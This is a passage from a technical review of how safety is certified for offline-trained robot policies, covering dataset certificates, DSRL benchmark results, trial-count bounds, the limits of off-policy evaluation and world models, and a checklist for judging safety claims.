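A selection that meets the safety target can still fail the audit if there are too few labels. If 15% of the selection is unsafe and the target allows up to 25%, an audit with 30 labels has only about a 52% chance of passing it. A designer can estimate this chance from the labels already collected and decide whether more would help. On PointGoal1, a navigation task, 200 labels led to a certificate about two thirds of the time, and Haroon and Fleming calculate that 360 would raise this to 90%. More labels don't help if the best available selection misses the target.

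Because the procedure checks selections in a fixed order, checking up to twelve of them does not increase the risk of certifying a bad one. It can certify a selection that misses the target only if the first such selection in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 10% chance of happening.

The 10% is the chance that the procedure issues a certificate and the certificate is wrong. It isn't the share of issued certificates that are wrong, which can be much higher. Haroon and Fleming repeated the random draw of 200 labels thousands of times:

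| Task | Draws that led to a certificate | Share of those certificates that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 100% |

Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore ask how likely the procedure was to issue one and how many times someone tried. A team that draws ten independent sets of labels and reports the one that passed could have up to a 65% chance of a false certificate.

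### Results on DSRL

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 DSRL tasks, with cost budgets of 20 for speed-limit tasks and 25 for navigation tasks. A task counts as safe if the average cost over five training runs is within budget. COptiDICE is an older method that limits cost by controlling how often the policy visits each state and action.

| Method | Safety information | Safe tasks out of 15 |
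|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | None | 2 |
| CDT | A cost on every step | 5 |
| CPQ | A cost on every step | 4 |
| COptiDICE | A cost on every step | 2 |
| Cloning every trajectory within budget | One bit per trajectory | 12 |
| Classifier, then cloning | 50 to 400 bits in total | 11 to 13 |
| Certified Safety Curation | 1,000 comparisons and 200 bits | 12 |

Only four of the 12 safe tasks had a certificate: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. On the other eight, the safe policy came from the uncertified fallback. One reason so few tasks had a certificate is that the test counts a trajectory with a cost of 26 as unsafe when the budget is 25, although a policy that copies it may do little harm.

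The three methods with per-step costs used cost limits that matched the budgets. CDT was safe on seven tasks when Haroon and Fleming picked its best cost target for each task. They didn't test FISOR, which kept its average cost well within a stricter budget on nine DSRL tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that per-step costs are useless.

The classifier learned from only the 50 to 400 labelled trajectories and did about as well as the full method, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from selecting whole trajectories, not from the comparisons. The labels it trained on can't also be used to certify its selection. When Haroon and Fleming used 100 labels for training and another 100 for the test, the classifier's selections were certified about as often as the original method's.

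Making the policy safer often reduced its reward substantially. On PointGoal1, the method's policy earned a reward of 7, compared with 17 for cloning the whole dataset and 20 for CDT, both of which exceeded the cost budget. On a drone task from a separate set of five, the method reduced the cost to zero but also cut the reward from 383 to 42. The certificate does not measure whether the policy still performs its task.

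Training on a certified selection can also make other methods safer. CDT exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on CarGoal1 and PointGoal1 when it was trained on all the data. When it was retrained on certified selections from the four tasks, it was safe in all 36 runs, but its reward on the two navigation tasks fell by about three quarters.

The labels in these experiments came from the simulator's costs. Haroon and Fleming reversed up to 30% of the comparisons at random, which lowered the safe share of the selections, especially on Swimmer, where it fell by 38 percentage points. The rate of false certificates never exceeded 10%, because the 200 calibration labels were still correct. Errors in those labels would be more serious, but the experiments didn't include any. If 30% of a selection is unsafe and the labeller misses a third of the unsafe trajectories, the selection appears to be 20% unsafe,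 and its chance of passing with 30 labels rises from 3% to 26%.

The comparisons were also easier than those a designer could collect. Haroon and Fleming took the clips from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the trajectories in each dataset, which requires knowing the costs in advance.

A target of at most 25% unsafe data suits DSRL, where between 9% and 52% of each dataset was safe in the tasks studied most closely. The same target would be meaningless for a fleet log in which 99.9% of drives are clean, because the whole log already meets it. Certifying an unsafe share below 0.1% would take about 2,300 labels in the selection, all of them safe. A safe-only dataset passes at any target given enough labels, but it contains no information about what a crash looks like.

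### Clean data, unsafe policy

The method failed on three tasks. On PointButton2 and PointCircle2, cloning all the trajectories truly within budget gave average costs of 33 and 44, above the budget of 25. Haroon and Fleming conclude that these datasets contain no safe subset that a method could use. The procedure correctly issued no certificate for either.

For PointCircle2, this conclusion is too strong. After training on the full dataset, CDT reached a cost of 10 there with a stricter cost target, so the data contained enough information to learn a safe policy, even though cloning the safe trajectories didn't produce one. On PointButton2, the only success was a classifier trained on 100 labels, with a cost of 24.5. This may have been luck, since classifiers trained on more labels failed.

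Swimmer, a swimming robot with a speed limit, failed for another reason. Its selection had no certificate, but only 14.5% of it was unsafe, below the 25% target. The cloned policy still had an average cost of 59, against a budget of 20. A larger selection made with the same scores gave a cost of 15, so Haroon and Fleming think the fallback removed data the policy needed. Cloning only trajectories within budget still gave a cost of 37.

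Distribution shift can cause this, because a certificate covers only the recorded trajectories and not the new states the policy reaches. In principle, the size of the copying errors gives a bound on the extra cost, but that bound grows with the square of the run's length, and Haroon and Fleming consider it far too loose to use.

Results can also differ between policies trained on similar data. On PointCircle1, which counts as a safe task, three of the five policies had average costs between 5 and 7, but the other two had 28 and 59. Neither the size nor the cleanliness of a selection predicted such failures well, so developers have to run the policy they plan to use.

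### Trials of the finished policy

The formula for rare events in a log also applies to test trials. If a policy completes $N$ independent trials without a violation, the highest violation rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that gives such a clean record a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives exact upper bounds on the violation rate for small tests: 13.9% after 20 trials without a violation and 5.8% after 50. Supporting a rate of 1% takes 300 such trials, and 0.1% takes 3,000. Even 1% may be far too high, because a delivery robot that makes 100 trips a day would have about one violation a day.

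One violation in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and supporting a 1% bound with one violation takes 473 trials. For a looser standard, a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) gives 45 trials with no failure, 77 with one and 105 with two.

These figures assume that the team set the number of trials in advance, or used a sequential test designed for stopping early. They also apply to one unchanged policy, so the count restarts after every fix. Testing many policies and keeping one that passed has the same problem as drawing new labels until a certificate appears. If 20 policies each have a 1% violation rate and each gets 300 trials, there is a 63% chance that at least one finishes without a violation, so the chosen policy needs fresh trials.

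Independent trials are hard to run on real robots. *Physical AI* points out that trials may share a set-up, an operator or a long period of continuous running. If a team runs 30 trials in each of ten rooms and the correlation within a room is 0.1, the formula for clustered data gives the 300 trials an effective sample size of about 77. The bound is then about 4% rather than 1%.

Trials are also evidence only about the conditions tested. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per setting with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal and keep its total cost within 100. Its policy exceeded that limit in 2% of episodes with perfect sensors, 11% with moderate sensor noise and 15% with stronger noise. They trained the policy through live practice, not on recorded data, but an offline policy could be just as sensitive to noise.

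The test result depends on the budget as much as on the noise. The policy passed GS and colleagues' test at a budget of 100, although it was trained to meet a budget of 25. Across nine settings with small disturbances, the average upper bound on its failure rate was 3% at a budget of 100 and 48% at a budget of 25.

A policy can also avoid violations by doing nothing or ending the episode early. GS and colleagues therefore count an episode as a failure if the robot exceeds the budget or doesn't complete the task. Another policy for the same robot exceeded the budget in 2% of episodes, but its combined failure rate was 8%, above the 5% limit.

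The trials test a skill together with the high-level policy that chose it. That policy can make a large difference, as the random choices among SAFER's skills showed, so a new high-level policy needs new trials even if the skills haven't changed.

### Estimating safety from the log alone

Three hundred live trials may be too dangerous for a policy that nobody has tested. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would perform using only data that another policy collected. A common version reweights the recorded runs:

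$$\hat J_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, C(\tau_i), \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $C(\tau_i)$ is the total cost of run *i*, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_\beta$ is the one that produced the data. Runs get more weight if the new policy would be more likely to produce them.

Suppose that at each of ten decisions, the recorded drivers were equally likely to brake early or late, while the new policy always brakes early. On average, only one recorded run in 1,024 matches the policy at every decision. That run gets a weight of 1,024 and the others get zero, so about two runs in a log of 2,000 determine the estimate. With 20 decisions, about one run in a million would match. More generally, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the ratios at each step are independent and identically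 distributed, the average squared weight grows exponentially with the length of the run.

More data can eventually overcome this when every action the new policy takes appears somewhere in the log. It can't help with actions that nobody recorded. Suppose the new policy squeezes between parked vans in 20% of its runs, which no recorded driver did. In the other 80% it behaves like the recorded drivers, who had a violation in 1% of such runs. Its violation rate is then

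$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2\,x$$

where *x* is the unknown rate between the vans. The log is compatible with any *x* from 0 to 1, so the answer lies between 0.8% and 20.8%. Another million recorded drives without that manoeuvre would leave the range almost as wide. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026), which concerns choices between software tools, proves the same point by giving the unrecorded actions their best and worst possible outcomes. Neither choice changes anything in the recorded data.

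Extra assumptions can narrow the range. Chen and colleagues describe work that assumes similar situations have similar average outcomes, so the outcomes of recorded actions limit the possible outcomes of similar unrecorded ones. This assumption is reasonable for small changes in speed on an open road, but risky near the last point at which a car can stop, where half a metre determines whether there is a crash.

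The reweighting formula can't identify an unsafe policy from a safe-only log. Every recorded cost is zero, so the formula estimates zero cost for any policy, including one that drives straight at the wall. FISOR's hazard estimates failed on such data for much the same reason. Off-policy cost estimates can be unreliable even when the data includes violations. Chemingui and colleagues describe them as highly unstable and designed their training method to avoid them.

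Off-policy evaluation is still useful for deciding whether a live test is worth the risk. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the log needs to cover only what the tested policy does, not what the best policy would do. It suggests using the width of the estimated range to decide whether to proceed, because a wide range means the data don't support a confident claim. This check should use separate runs from training, since *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) finds that evaluating a rule on the data that produced it leaves a bias.

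Testing the policy inside a learned world model avoids the weights, but it relies on the model to predict failures correctly. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models overrated weak robot policies because they showed failed grasps as successes. Its own model cut the average error in predicted success rates from 13 to 7 percentage points. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared how policies fail in seven world models and in a reference environment. All seven poorly reproduced the stage at which each policy failed, including the model that best predicted overall success rates.

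The usual accuracy checks may not reveal this. Singh made 18 copies of a learned simulator and trained each a little further on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's next step better than the original did, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. A better check was to take a policy that was known to walk, run it in each simulator, and see how well it followed its commands. This check requires a trusted policy, and it was tested only on simulators that came from the same original.

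### A checklist for safety claims

Someone who reads that a learned skill is safe can ask:

- **What does "safe" mean here?** On DSRL it means an average cost within a limit, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* says explicitly that its results don't show safety at every step. Ask for the share of runs with any violation.
- **How many separate violations did the learner see, and of which kinds?** If there were none, ask what replaced them: a written rule, a simulator, staged failures or a ban on unfamiliar states.
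- **Who labelled the data, and how often were they wrong?** Look for a second check of a random sample that includes steps nobody flagged.
- **Does the evidence concern the data or the policy?** A certificate for a dataset doesn't cover the policy trained on it.
- **How many independent trials did this exact policy complete?** If there were no violations, divide 3 by that number. If there were some, ask for the upper bound.
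- **Did the trials match the intended use?** Sensor noise, a wet road, a new object or a new high-level policy can each invalidate the result.
- **Did the policy also do its task?** A robot that stands still has no violations.
- **Does any of the evidence rely on actions that nobody recorded or tried?** For those actions, ask for a range and for the assumptions behind it.
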